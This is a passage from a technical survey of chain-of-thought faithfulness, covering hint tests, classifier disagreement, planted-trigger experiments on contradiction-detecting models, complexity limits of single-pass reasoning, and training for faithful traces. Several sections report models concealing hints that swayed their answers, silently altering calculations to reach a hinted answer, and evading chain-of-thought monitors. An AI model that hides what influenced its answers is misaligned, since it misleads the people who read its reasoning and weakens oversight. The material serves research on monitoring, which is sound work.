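An intervention can produce a hidden state that the network would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem. According to *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, the 2025 paper found that a non-trivial share of large patching effects are spurious. In these cases, the patch activates pathways that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

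The library measures how far a patched state is from the average ordinary state, scaled by how much ordinary states vary, and flags any distance above 2. That limit is sensible for a single number but too low for a long vector. If a hidden state has 1,000 numbers that follow a normal distribution, ordinary states are themselves about 32 from the average. An experimenter working with whole hidden states would have to set the limit using unaltered runs.

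Copying states between the two versions of Anne's problem carries less risk, because both states come from ordinary runs on very similar text. The edit that reverses the model's leaning is riskier because it combines a detected conflict with a leaning towards True, and a well-trained halting model may never be in that state. Setting attention heads to zero, as Lee and colleagues did, also tends to take a model further from its normal behaviour than copying states from another prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of method can change which parts of a network seem important, so a result that appears with only one method is less reliable.

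Backup pathways create the opposite problem by making a real cause look weak. When researchers disable one attention head, others that are normally inactive sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. If a head normally adds 10 to the score of False and a backup restores 7, the experimenter measures a loss of only 3. The 14-billion-parameter model that rejected a correct CountDown solution and then accepted it may have recovered through such a backup, its written correction, or both.

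*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several interventions. In a halting model, copying the internal state suspected of causing halts into a consistent run should cause a halt, and removing it from a contradictory run should prevent one. Copying unrelated states should have neither effect. The results should also hold for contradictions in a form the experimenter didn't use to find the state, such as "Anne is not young" in place of "not cold or not nice".

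## Whether the reasoning names what influenced the answer

The hint test only requires changing the prompt, whereas editing a trace or a hidden state requires control over how the model runs. The experimenter adds a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D", and checks whether the model switches to D and whether its trace mentions the professor. Because the experimenter planted the cue, they know at least one influence on the answer in advance.

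### Counting acknowledged switches

The model answers each question with and without the cue. Only the switches count, meaning the cases where the cue points to an option the model hadn't chosen and the model then chooses it:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches whose trace acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all switches to the cued option}}$$

Suppose a model answers 500 questions. When the cue is added, it keeps its answer on 400, switches to the cued option on 80 and switches to another option on 20. If 20 of the traces for those 80 questions mention the professor, the rate is 25%.

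Some of those 80 switches may be accidental. *Inference-Time-Compute*, the first version of a study by Chua and Evans (2025), found that models change 1–5% of their answers for reasons unrelated to the cue. If 10 of the 80 switches were accidental and their traces never mentioned the professor, the rate among the rest would be 20 out of 70, or 29%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by asking open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to arrive at the suggested answer by chance. It also uses only wrong hints, on questions the model had answered correctly without them.

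### Results from 2023 to 2026

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe two of the 2023 paper's cues, a suggested answer and a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models wrote plausible explanations but rarely mentioned the cue.

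Chua and Evans found that models trained to write long reasoning acknowledged cues more often than ordinary models did. When the cue was the professor's opinion, a reasoning model from Alibaba acknowledged it 52% of the time and one from Google 47% (54% in the study's summary), compared with 13% for the best of six ordinary models. When the cue was a black square marking the suggested option, the rates were 17%, 28% and 3%, respectively. The models acknowledged the influence of the question "Are you sure?" occasionally at most. A model that listed everything in its prompt would also score well on this test, so Chua and Evans checked how often the models cited cues that hadn't changed their answers. The reasoning models still did better.

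The results in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025), were less encouraging. Averaged over several kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints it used and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Anthropic gives rates of 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models acknowledged fewer hints on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones. Outcome-based training raised the rate only slightly, so we can't expect the outcome reward in the last stage of Conflict-Aware Fusion to make verdicts more faithful by itself. But the models in this study could answer the questions without their traces, so the results may not apply to tasks that require them.

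The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on whether researchers check the reasoning or the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that reasoning models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers to the user. These figures come from counting keywords. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses the same approach, looking for "professor", "expert" or "authority" after a professor's hint, and for "source" or "evaluation" after some others. A keyword search misses paraphrases, and it can also match a word like "source" in a passage unrelated to the hint. Reasoning texts are usually longer than answers, so accidental matches could account for part of the gap.

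### DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles

Cornish and Rogers examined every response, including those where the hint didn't change the answer. In each puzzle, the model had to work out the position of an object in a row, such as which of five birds is furthest left. They took 281 puzzles from an existing benchmark and wrote 164 themselves. Without a hint, DeepSeek-R1 solved all but one.

Every hint pointed to option (A), so it was helpful on the 146 puzzles where (A) was correct and harmful on the other 299. The weak hint was a user's remark that the answer might be (A), with a request for the model's opinion. The strong hint was a developer's note that the correct answer was (A). Cornish and Rogers counted how often the trace mentioned the hint and how often it rechecked the solution, for example by considering another arrangement:

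| Hint | Helpful: mentioned | Helpful: rechecked | Harmful: mentioned | Harmful: rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.3% | – | 62.9% |
| Weak | 4.1% | 54.8% | 29.8% | 71.9% |
| Strong | 1.4% | 45.2% | 94.6% | 99.7% |

The strong hint made DeepSeek-R1 switch from a correct answer to (A) only 31 times, and the model acknowledged the hint in 30 of those traces. It would therefore score 97% on the usual hint test. In one of these traces, the model worked out that the answer was (B), noted that this contradicted the developer's note, suggested that it might have misread the question, and answered (A).

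The model seems to have mentioned hints when they conflicted with its own solution. It typically solved the puzzle first, so a harmful hint created a discrepancy to discuss, whereas a helpful hint matched the answer it already had.

A trace that doesn't mention a helpful hint could still be faithful if the model solved the puzzle without using the hint. Cornish and Rogers reply that the model still had to choose to ignore the hint, and that a faithful trace would include that choice. This standard is too strict, because no trace can list everything in the prompt that made no difference. The drop in rechecking from 62.3% to 45.2% is better evidence of unfaithfulness, since it suggests that the strong hint affected the model even though only two of the 146 traces mentioned it. But the researchers also measured rechecking from the text, and they acknowledge that the underlying computation may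 not have changed. The puzzles were also very easy for the model, so the hints could do little to change its answers.

### The same traces under three classifiers

Studies report very different acknowledgement rates for DeepSeek-R1. The 59% rate comes from *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, a later version of Chua and Evans's study. The last three rows come from *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), which ran three classifiers on the same traces.

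| Study | Cue | Switches acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | A professor's opinion | 59% |
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | Average of several hints | 39% |
| Cornish and Rogers | A developer's note | 97% |
| Young, text patterns only | Five kinds of hint | 91.6% |
| Young, text patterns and a panel of three models | The same | 94.8% |
| Young, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | The same | 74.8% |

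The first three studies used different questions and prompts, so many things could explain their disagreement. Young's three rates differ only because of the classifier. Across twelve open-weight models and 10,276 switched answers, the rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. (The first may be wrong, because the paper's separate figures for each kind of hint imply about 82%.)

The two methods disagreed most on hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. Of 2,034 such cases, the combined method counted 883 as acknowledged that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened only twice. The methods agreed on 56.5% of the cases, when chance would have produced about 54%. A text pattern matches any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 was supposed to accept a mention only if the trace treated the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

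Suppose a model writes in its trace that the professor chose D and that it will work the problem out independently, then answers D. If it switched to D because of the professor, the trace mentions the cue but misrepresents its role. The looser standard is enough for learning that a hint was present, but explaining why the model chose D requires the stricter one.

The choice of method also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under the combined method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. The two methods gave rates of 80.2% and 56.9% for OLMo-3-7B, which is close in size to the larger halting model. Sun and colleagues left the hint test out of their comparison of faithfulness measures because of this sensitivity.

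### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Even a perfect classifier would only establish that a trace left out the cue. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that this may make the trace incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text has to leave out most of what happens in the network. They ran the hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and for every model, dataset and hint it labelled at least 80% of the switched cases unfaithful. In one of their other tests on the traces labelled unfaithful, replacing the trace with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%.

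Their strongest evidence concerns traces that never name the cue. They split the cue's influence on the probability of the cued answer into a direct and a mediated effect, much like the effects of the premises on a halt. To find the mediated effect, they kept the question without the cue and replaced the original trace with the one the model had written after seeing the cue. If the cued answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original trace and 0.40 with the replacement, the mediated effect is 0.30, even though neither the question nor the trace mentions the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the mediated effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three datasets. These traces therefore influenced the answer and were not just explanations added after it was fixed.

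However, as with refusals of harmful requests, a trace can have a large mediated effect and still explain little. The professor may have led the model to argue for D, and that argument may have led it to answer D, but someone monitoring the model for improper influences would see only the argument.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ would mention the cue:

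$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sampled traces that switch to the cued answer, and $c$ is the number of those that mention the cue. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor's opinion as the cue, the estimate approached 0.9 with 16 traces. They take this rise as a sign that the model often uses the cue without writing it down. But the formula rises with $k$ whenever any trace mentions the cue. If 5 of 100 traces mention it, the estimate is 0.05 for one trace and 0.59 for sixteen, even though the other 95 traces are no more informative.

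They reply that occasional faithfulness would make the estimate grow similarly for every cue, but it barely rose for cues in metadata or black squares. This could also happen if a single trace mentions some cues less often than others. If one trace in 1,000 mentioned a black square, sampling sixteen traces would raise the estimate to only 1.6%.

The language model used to label their traces was also unreliable. Only 36% of the traces it labeled as mentioning the cue did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. These errors nearly cancel in the total, since about 116 traces mentioned the cue for every 100 it labeled that way, but they make its label for any single trace almost useless. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the comparison using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

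Chua and Evans give a reason to expect models to mention the cue. In their study, even the ordinary models related to the reasoning models wrote 10 to 15 sentences on average, and acknowledging the cue would have taken only one. Telling ordinary models to include all relevant factors made little difference, so a lack of space or a misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to fully explain why models omit the cue.

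In a comment on the first version of the study, a member of the team also argued for the hint test over methods that edit the trace. A model can add 10 and 10 without writing any reasoning, so editing the trace will not change its answer, and an editing test will never count the trace as faithful. Researchers would still want to detect it if the model were lying about such a simple sum. The team member also objected that forcing an immediate answer after a planted mistake gives the model no chance to correct the mistake in writing.

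### Misleading reasons on ordinary prompts

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. They used 4,834 pairs of questions, including one pair about an Indian river and an Argentine salt flat. One question in each pair is whether X exceeds Y, and the other is whether Y exceeds X, so one answer must be Yes and the other No. Fifteen models answered each question ten times.

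The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. In some pairs, the model gave a film different release dates, which supported the same answer to both questions. In others, it kept the facts and changed the standard of comparison. Probes could partly predict the leaning from hidden states before the reasoning began, which is consistent with the model settling on its answer first.

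These percentages look far better than the hint test's, but the two tests use different denominators. The hint test counts only cases where the cue changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all the pairs, including the many on which a bias had no visible effect. Some of the flagged pairs were also noise. When the researchers collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, about a quarter of the flagged pairs no longer met the conditions.

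*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examines how well a model knows a fact that a document contradicts, another influence that needs no planted hint. Eight models answered 200 questions under different instructions, sometimes accepting the document's claim and sometimes rejecting it. In 71 cases, the same model made opposite decisions about the same question. Traces for opposite decisions had a similarity score of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for matching decisions and 0.140 for unrelated questions.

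One model, for instance, twice described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer, the discoverer of a comet and a guitar teacher, but only once accepted a document's claim that he was a politician. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the reasoning mostly displays knowledge and reveals little about the decision. But before comparing the traces, he removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which were the most likely to show which source the model followed.

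### A hint test for false verdicts

The ordinary hint test would reveal little about a halting model. The model learned a template for contradictory problems that doesn't mention any premises, so its trace will omit nearly everything that influenced the halt. A better test would check whether an irrelevant cue can make the model write a false verdict.

The experimenter could put a harmless phrase, such as "These notes were copied twice", in front of most of the contradictory problems in the training data and only a few of the consistent ones. The phrase would then predict a contradiction without affecting the logic. After training, the experimenter would add it to Anne's original, consistent problem and ask whether she is nice. The correct answer is still True. If the model switches to False, its trace could take several forms:

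| Trace before the answer False | Is its claim about the premises true? | Does it mention the phrase? |
|---|---|---|
| The notes were copied twice. Halt. | It makes no claim | Yes |
| The notes were copied twice, so the premises conflict. Halt. | No | Yes |
| Premises are consistent. | Yes | No |
| There is a contradiction between the premises. Halt. | No | No |

The third trace omits the phrase but contains nothing false, so one could defend it as incomplete. The fourth trace includes the false claim that the premises contradict each other, which more detail wouldn't correct. Since they don't contradict each other, finding a real contradiction can't be why the model halted. On a problem with contradictory premises, the same claim would be true whether the model had checked the premises or reacted to the phrase.

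A false verdict is also easier to score than an omission. A logic program can show that the premises are consistent, and a text search can find the word "contradiction" in a fixed template. Nobody has to judge whether the trace gives the phrase enough weight, which Young's classifiers disagreed about.

Halting models might sometimes report a contradiction in consistent premises even when no cue is present, so the test needs a control. Suppose a model is given 200 consistent problems and falsely reports a contradiction in 4 of them with no added phrase, in 6 with an unfamiliar phrase such as "These notes were typed on Monday", and in 70 with the trained phrase. Subtracting the 6 from the 70 would attribute roughly 64 false verdicts, or 32% of the problems, to the trained phrase.

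These results would still leave open whether the verdict affects the answer, because the phrase might cause the model to write the false verdict, which then causes it to halt. One test would be to keep the phrase but force the verdict to be "Premises are consistent". Whatever the result, a reader who trusted the original trace would look for a conflict that didn't exist.

Retraining a model with a planted phrase shows what this kind of training allows, but it doesn't test Bao and colleagues' finished models. A tester could instead put the phrase in a few worked examples in those models' prompts, though it might have no effect after so much training on a fixed format. The simplest option is to reuse the harmless fact "Anne is not cold or not tall", whose form may already serve as a cue in the benchmark, and add it to the consistent problem about Anne. If a finished model then reports a contradiction,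 it has made a false claim.

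## When the text has to carry the computation

Some problems require more sequential steps than a model can perform before writing its next token. If the model reliably solves them after writing a trace, the trace must have carried part of the computation. Whether this applies to a halting model depends on how many sequential steps are needed to find the contradiction and on what the model writes before its verdict.

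### Why a single pass allows a limited number of steps

A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a chain of dependent deductions uses up layers. A model with 28 layers performs 28 rounds of computation before it chooses a token. A longer prompt adds positions, which the model processes in parallel, but no layers.

Attention doesn't remove this limit. At each layer, a position attends to earlier positions' outputs from the layer below, so information in the hidden states moves up one layer at a time until it reaches the top. There it can only influence the choice of the next token. That token enters at the bottom layer, and later positions can build on it with all their layers. Once the model has written "Anne is rough", for example, it has every layer available to work out what follows. But a token chosen from 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state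 contains more than a thousand numbers.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that a model of fixed depth that writes T intermediate steps can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained transformers with and without intermediate steps on four tasks. Modular addition can be done in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest form. The other three tasks, combining permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit of logic gates, probably have to be done in sequence. Models that didn't write intermediate steps needed a great many layers for these tasks or failed completely, while models that did needed only a small number of layers to succeed.

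The amount of writing matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate the number of written steps to standard classes of problems:

| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve (the class TC⁰) |
| About log n | At most those that need only logarithmic memory (the class L) |
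| About n | All regular languages, which includes tracking a machine with a fixed number of states |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

Horn-clause satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a set of facts, if-then rules and prohibitions can all be true together, which is very close to the premise check in Conflict-Aware Fusion. A model can solve this problem with polynomially many steps, but if the usual conjectures of complexity theory hold, no ordinary transformer can solve it in a single pass for inputs of every length.

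These theorems apply to inputs of unlimited length and idealised versions of attention. They establish what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may never find that setting. They also assume that a model gains sequential steps only by writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which gain steps without writing by repeating their layers. The halting models are ordinary transformers, so the limit applies to them.

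### A verdict with no working

In the preference training, both traces for a contradictory problem begin with "Step 1:", then one continues with "Detect contradiction between premises" and the other with "Premises are consistent". The first word after the colon therefore determines the verdict, before the model has written anything about Anne. If the model detects the contradiction, it has to do so in its hidden states before it writes "Detect", within the depth of a single forward pass.

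The sentence can pass the result of that detection on to the answer, but it can't be the computation that detected the contradiction. A model that kept to this template would also gain no formal power by writing it, because the template is the same length whether the contradiction is one step away or a hundred. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) tighten the result in the second row of the table by showing that a transformer whose written steps grow only with the logarithm of the input length stays within TC⁰, the class that already limits a transformer without a trace. The same limit applies to a fixed number of steps. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, links constant-length output to systematic underperformance on multistep tasks.

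A written verdict can affect the answer even if it only passes on a result the model has already computed. Suppose a 28-layer model detects a contradiction at layer 24. Without a written verdict, the position that chooses between True and False has only four layers left to use the result. Once the model has written "contradiction", that position can use the word from the first layer. If the model detects the contradiction at layer 10 instead, the answer position has 18 layers left to use the result directly, and the written word may be redundant. The verdict might therefore matter more for contradictions that are hard to find. Forcing a false verdict on contradictions of increasing depth would test this.

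The argument depends on what the finished models write. The fine-tuning examples begin with "Step 1: Verify facts", and real deductions could follow that line. The final training stage rewards any trace that ends in the right answer. If Bao and colleagues' models write out deductions before their verdicts, some of the detection could be happening in that text.

Such a trace would derive in writing that Anne is cold, then rough, then young, then nice, and only then state the conflict with the second fact. Each deduction would start from the one written before it, so a deeper contradiction would need more lines but no more layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that a one-layer model must write at least k tokens to follow k links through a sequence, unless its size grows with the input, and that a number of tokens proportional to k is enough. By that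 standard, a one-layer model would need about four written steps to find the conflict about Anne, and the preferred template contains none of them.

### How deep the contradiction would have to be

Real halting models have many more layers, so they may not need written steps for a contradiction as shallow as Anne's. If we treat "green or blue" as a single starting point, her rules form a graph with five nodes: the colours, cold, rough, young and nice. The premises contradict each other if paths lead from the colours to both cold and nice.

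Merrill and Sabharwal prove in their 2025 paper that a transformer can find out whether a path connects two nodes in a graph of $n$ nodes with

$$\text{layers} = 18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

Their construction records which nodes have a direct link, then combines these links into paths of up to two links, then four, then eight, rather than following the path link by link. Each doubling takes two layers. Anne's graph needs three doublings and so 24 layers.

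Qwen2-1.5B has 28 layers, enough for a graph of 32 nodes, and Qwen3-8B has 36, enough for 512 nodes. If each graph is a single chain of rules, the contradictions are 31 and 511 deductions deep. On this estimate, neither halting model would need to write out its reasoning for any contradiction as shallow as the one in the benchmark's printed example.

The estimate assumes more favorable conditions than the halting models have. The construction uses hand-chosen weights, receives the graph as a table of links and needs $n^3$ blank tokens to work in. For 32 nodes that is 32,768 tokens, while the fine-tuning examples had at most 512. Some of its attention heads also attend to later tokens, which the halting models can't do. But it uses 17 layers for preparation that a trained network might do in fewer, so the formula gives a sufficient number of layers, not the minimum.

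The same paper also measures what models learn. The researchers trained transformers to track a running product of permutations of five objects without writing anything, and recorded the longest sequence at which the best model of each depth was at least 95% accurate. The results fit

$$\text{layers} = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$$

so a model with 24 layers could handle about 310 permutations in a single pass. Each model had trained on 100 million sequences of this one task, though, while the halting models had about 11,200 fine-tuning examples.

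Models without such specialised training do much less computation before they write. In Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems, a value that took two calculations was seldom readable before Qwen2.5-7B, which also has 28 layers, began its trace. On this evidence, written working may start to help with contradictions two or three deductions deep, but a 28-layer model might not strictly need it until they are dozens deep.

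An experimenter could narrow this range by inserting extra rules between "young" and "nice" and comparing two models with the same number of layers, one that gives its verdict first and one that writes its deductions first. If the verdict-first model were following the chain in its hidden states, its accuracy should fall at some depth where the other model still succeeds. If it kept detecting contradictions hundreds of steps deep, it would probably be using a shortcut. Each chain would also need a consistent version with the same wording.

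### Hints that take work to follow

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. They expected models to hide a hint's influence more easily when following the hint took no work, and tested this by giving Google's Gemini models difficult science questions with misleading hints. A simple hint gives an answer directly, while a complex hint has to be decoded. For example, a complex hint might give the correct option as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the hinted answer is C.

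The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They gave the answer suggested by a complex hint about as rarely as they did with no hint, and when they did follow a complex hint, they decoded it in the trace.

Dhoot (2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. For each model, he chose 60 questions that it answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint. Unacknowledged use of simple hints exceeded the baseline in every model, by between 3 percentage points (gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b) and 38 (GPT-5.5). With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B.

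The models may have ignored complex hints because they couldn't decode them or because they were less likely to use them even when they could. Dhoot notes that the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. In a separate test, nearly every model could decode nearly every kind of hint with a written trace, which makes inability a less likely explanation, at least for models that write out their reasoning.

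That test also measured how much each model needed its trace, as its accuracy with a trace minus its accuracy when forced to answer immediately. This need varied by both model and task. Most models needed a trace to multiply numbers of several digits, but GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did not. Almost all the models solved short deductive puzzles without a trace, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b needed one for those too.

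The puzzles are weaker evidence about halting than they first seem because, unlike Anne's problem, they don't require a chain of deductions. A typical puzzle states that the correct option is not A and that its position is odd. A model can check each condition against every option in parallel, so three conditions require no more sequential steps than one. This may be why adding conditions barely changed the models' accuracy when they answered without a trace.

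Whether a model needed a trace to decode a hint also poorly predicted whether it would disclose the hint. Across all combinations of model and hint, the models concealed fewer than 30% of the hints they followed, even where they could have decoded them silently. A model may therefore write out a computation that it could have done internally, so a halting model's written deductions about Anne don't by themselves show that it needed to write them.

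Dhoot then followed one model, OLMo-3, through its training, using 100 questions and simple hints only. The order of its stages resembles that of Conflict-Aware Fusion:

| Stage | How often it followed the hint | How often it concealed this |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 10% | Highest of the four |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nearly twice as often | 43% |
| Preference training (DPO) | Slightly less | Above 50% |
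| Reinforcement learning | Lowest of the four | About the same as after DPO |

The high rate after pretraining mostly reflects broken output, such as traces that kept repeating the question. The change after preference training is more worrying, because in an estimated 42% of cases the model silently altered a number, a sign or a step so that its calculation reached the hinted answer. A halting model could similarly learn to write deductions that lead to a contradiction it was already going to report. These results come from one model given simple hints, which require no computation, so they don't show whether training changes what happens when a model needs its trace to compute the answer.

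### Text that helps without its meaning

A model may need extra tokens before its answer without needing them to contain reasoning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers to write rows of dots before answering. The models could then solve two hard algorithmic tasks that they couldn't solve when they answered immediately. One task was finding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Learning to use the dots was difficult and required detailed supervision designed for the purpose, which may explain why dots hadn't helped the models that Wei et al. and Lanham et al. tested.

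The dots help because each one adds a position where the model can check something in parallel, such as a combination of items. They don't pass intermediate results back to the bottom layer. Merrill and Sabharwal treat such padding as extra width and prove that a polynomial amount of it leaves a fixed-depth transformer within TC⁰. So dots could help a halting model compare many pairs of premises at once, but they couldn't extend a chain of deductions beyond what its layers allow. The words of a fixed template might work the same way, with the model using their positions but not their meaning.

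Meaningful text can have this effect too. Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers to solve mazes by imitating the traces of a search program. They trained other models on data that paired each maze with an unrelated trace. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and in some cases better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid traces before a correct solution.

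This doesn't refute the theory, which applies when a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers provide. The models may have been able to solve the mazes in a single pass, or they may have used the tokens to store results that don't match the tokens' usual meaning. Dhoot says the second possibility limits his own conclusions, since a model could need its trace and still write it in a form that no reader can interpret.

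The same experiment would be easy to run on halting models. The trainer would pair each contradictory problem with the correct verdict but take the deductions before it from an unrelated problem. If the model halted just as accurately as one trained on the right deductions, its accuracy wouldn't depend on learning to derive the contradiction in writing. The test should include contradictions that take more steps to derive than a single forward pass is likely to handle, because the content of the deductions ought to matter for those.

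### Why a small model isn't automatically faithful

Lanham and colleagues compared models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters by how often writing a trace changed their answers. The model with 13 billion parameters depended on its trace the most. Larger models depended on it less, and so did smaller ones, although one might expect smaller models to depend on it more because they can do less in a single pass.

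Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) challenged this way of measuring faithfulness in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They found similar trends in three other model families under certain conditions. But after they corrected for the models' preferences for particular answer options, the measure closely followed accuracy, with an R² of 0.74. A model that can answer a question correctly without a trace will usually give the same answer with one, so it scores as unfaithful because it is good at the task. A halting model that could answer every problem correctly without a verdict would get the worst possible score, whether or not it followed the verdicts it wrote.

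More recent evidence gives small models no clear advantage. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added misleading or helpful cues to general knowledge questions and had another model judge from the trace whether the cue had changed the answer. They scored the judge by

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

where recall is the share of influenced answers it identified and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared. A judge that identified 12% of the influenced answers and raised no false alarms would score about 35%. Before any training for faithfulness, that was the score for Qwen3-4B and also for Qwen3-235B, a model almost sixty times larger. Knowledge questions don't force a model to write out a computation, however, so this comparison doesn't test small models where they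 should need their traces most.

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied how much the same models needed a trace. They gave four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, then edited the traces. On questions that depend on knowledge, replacing one word with its opposite affected the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. They argue that the models can often recall the answer in English, but know less in Yoruba and have to use their reasoning.

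Mathematics and logic questions showed no such rise under this edit, as one would expect if the models had to work out those answers in every language. Replacing the whole trace with dots also gave different trends for the two kinds of question. Two findings make the explanation less certain. Only 35% of the responses in Yoruba were valid, compared with 97% in English, so the valid ones may not be typical. Within a single language, the models also didn't depend more on their traces for answers they were less sure of.

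A halting model can't recall whether Anne is nice, because she appears only in the prompt. But it could learn a fixed response to "not … or not …", and then it wouldn't need its trace, just as it wouldn't if it remembered a fact. A small model may be especially likely to learn such a response if the full deduction is difficult for it.

Parameter count is also only a rough guide to how many sequential steps a model can take. Qwen2-1.5B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model both have 28 layers, so the larger one gets no more sequential steps per token, although it can do more in each. A model that can't do every step internally depends on its text only if the text contains the missing steps. If Qwen2-1.5B can't carry out four deductions in its hidden states, a template that begins with the verdict leaves it no room to write them out first. It can then only guess or rely on the wording of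 the premises, and its verdict will look the same as one based on a real check.

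## Training stated reasons that determine the answer

The final stage of Conflict-Aware Fusion rewards only the parsed answer, so a model that writes "Premises are consistent" about Anne's contradictory problem and then answers False still gets full reward. A better training method would have to make false verdicts rarer and also make the answer depend on the verdict, since a method can do either without the other.

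### Text that outlives its use

Suppose a contradictory problem has a single query. Let $q$ be the probability that the model writes "contradiction", and let $F(1,1)$ and $F(1,0)$ be the probabilities that it answers False after writing "contradiction" and "consistent". If $z$ is the model's score for "contradiction" relative to "consistent", an outcome reward of +1 or −1 pushes that score, on average, by an amount proportional to

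$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial z} = 2q(1-q)\,[F(1,1) - F(1,0)]$$

The bracket measures how much the verdict changes the answer. With $q = 0.9$, the result is 0.17 if the verdict changes the probability of False by 0.94, and 0.005 if the change is only 0.03. Outcome training therefore does little to correct or remove a verdict that the answer ignores.

Researchers call text that persists in this way vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function. A halting model might need its written verdict early in training, then learn to answer directly from the premises but still write the verdict, because an outcome reward reinforces every part of a successful trace. Fine-tuning and preference training have already made the model very likely to write the verdict, so it can persist without further reward.

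An outcome reward can also weaken the verdict's influence. When the model writes "consistent" about contradictory premises, a False answer earns +1 and a True answer −1, so training raises $F(1,0)$ and the model learns to disregard the wrong verdict. Bao and colleagues' models may have had many chances to learn this, because they scored only 0.344 on contradictory problems when the final stage began. They could have recovered by writing better verdicts, by ignoring bad ones, or both.

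Forcing a false verdict at several points during this stage would show which happened. If the forced verdict changed the answer less and less often, the text would be losing its influence. Penalising length would discourage useless sentences, but a model that can solve the problem without a trace might then write nothing. The penalty could also favour abbreviations that readers can't interpret.

### Rewarding steps that the source supports

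An obvious remedy is to reward the steps as well as the answer. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* for small reasoning models that answer questions about a passage. They call a sentence faithful if the passage supports it. This is closer to validity, because their method, FaithRL, doesn't test whether the sentence affects the answer.

They first measured how often answers that looked correct came with unsupported reasoning. On questions about news articles, the passage supported 67.4% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but only 6% of the model's reasoning traces had no unsupported sentences. Many of the unsupported sentences were unimportant. When the researchers counted only the sentences most relevant to the answer, 39.1% of the traces had no unsupported sentences.

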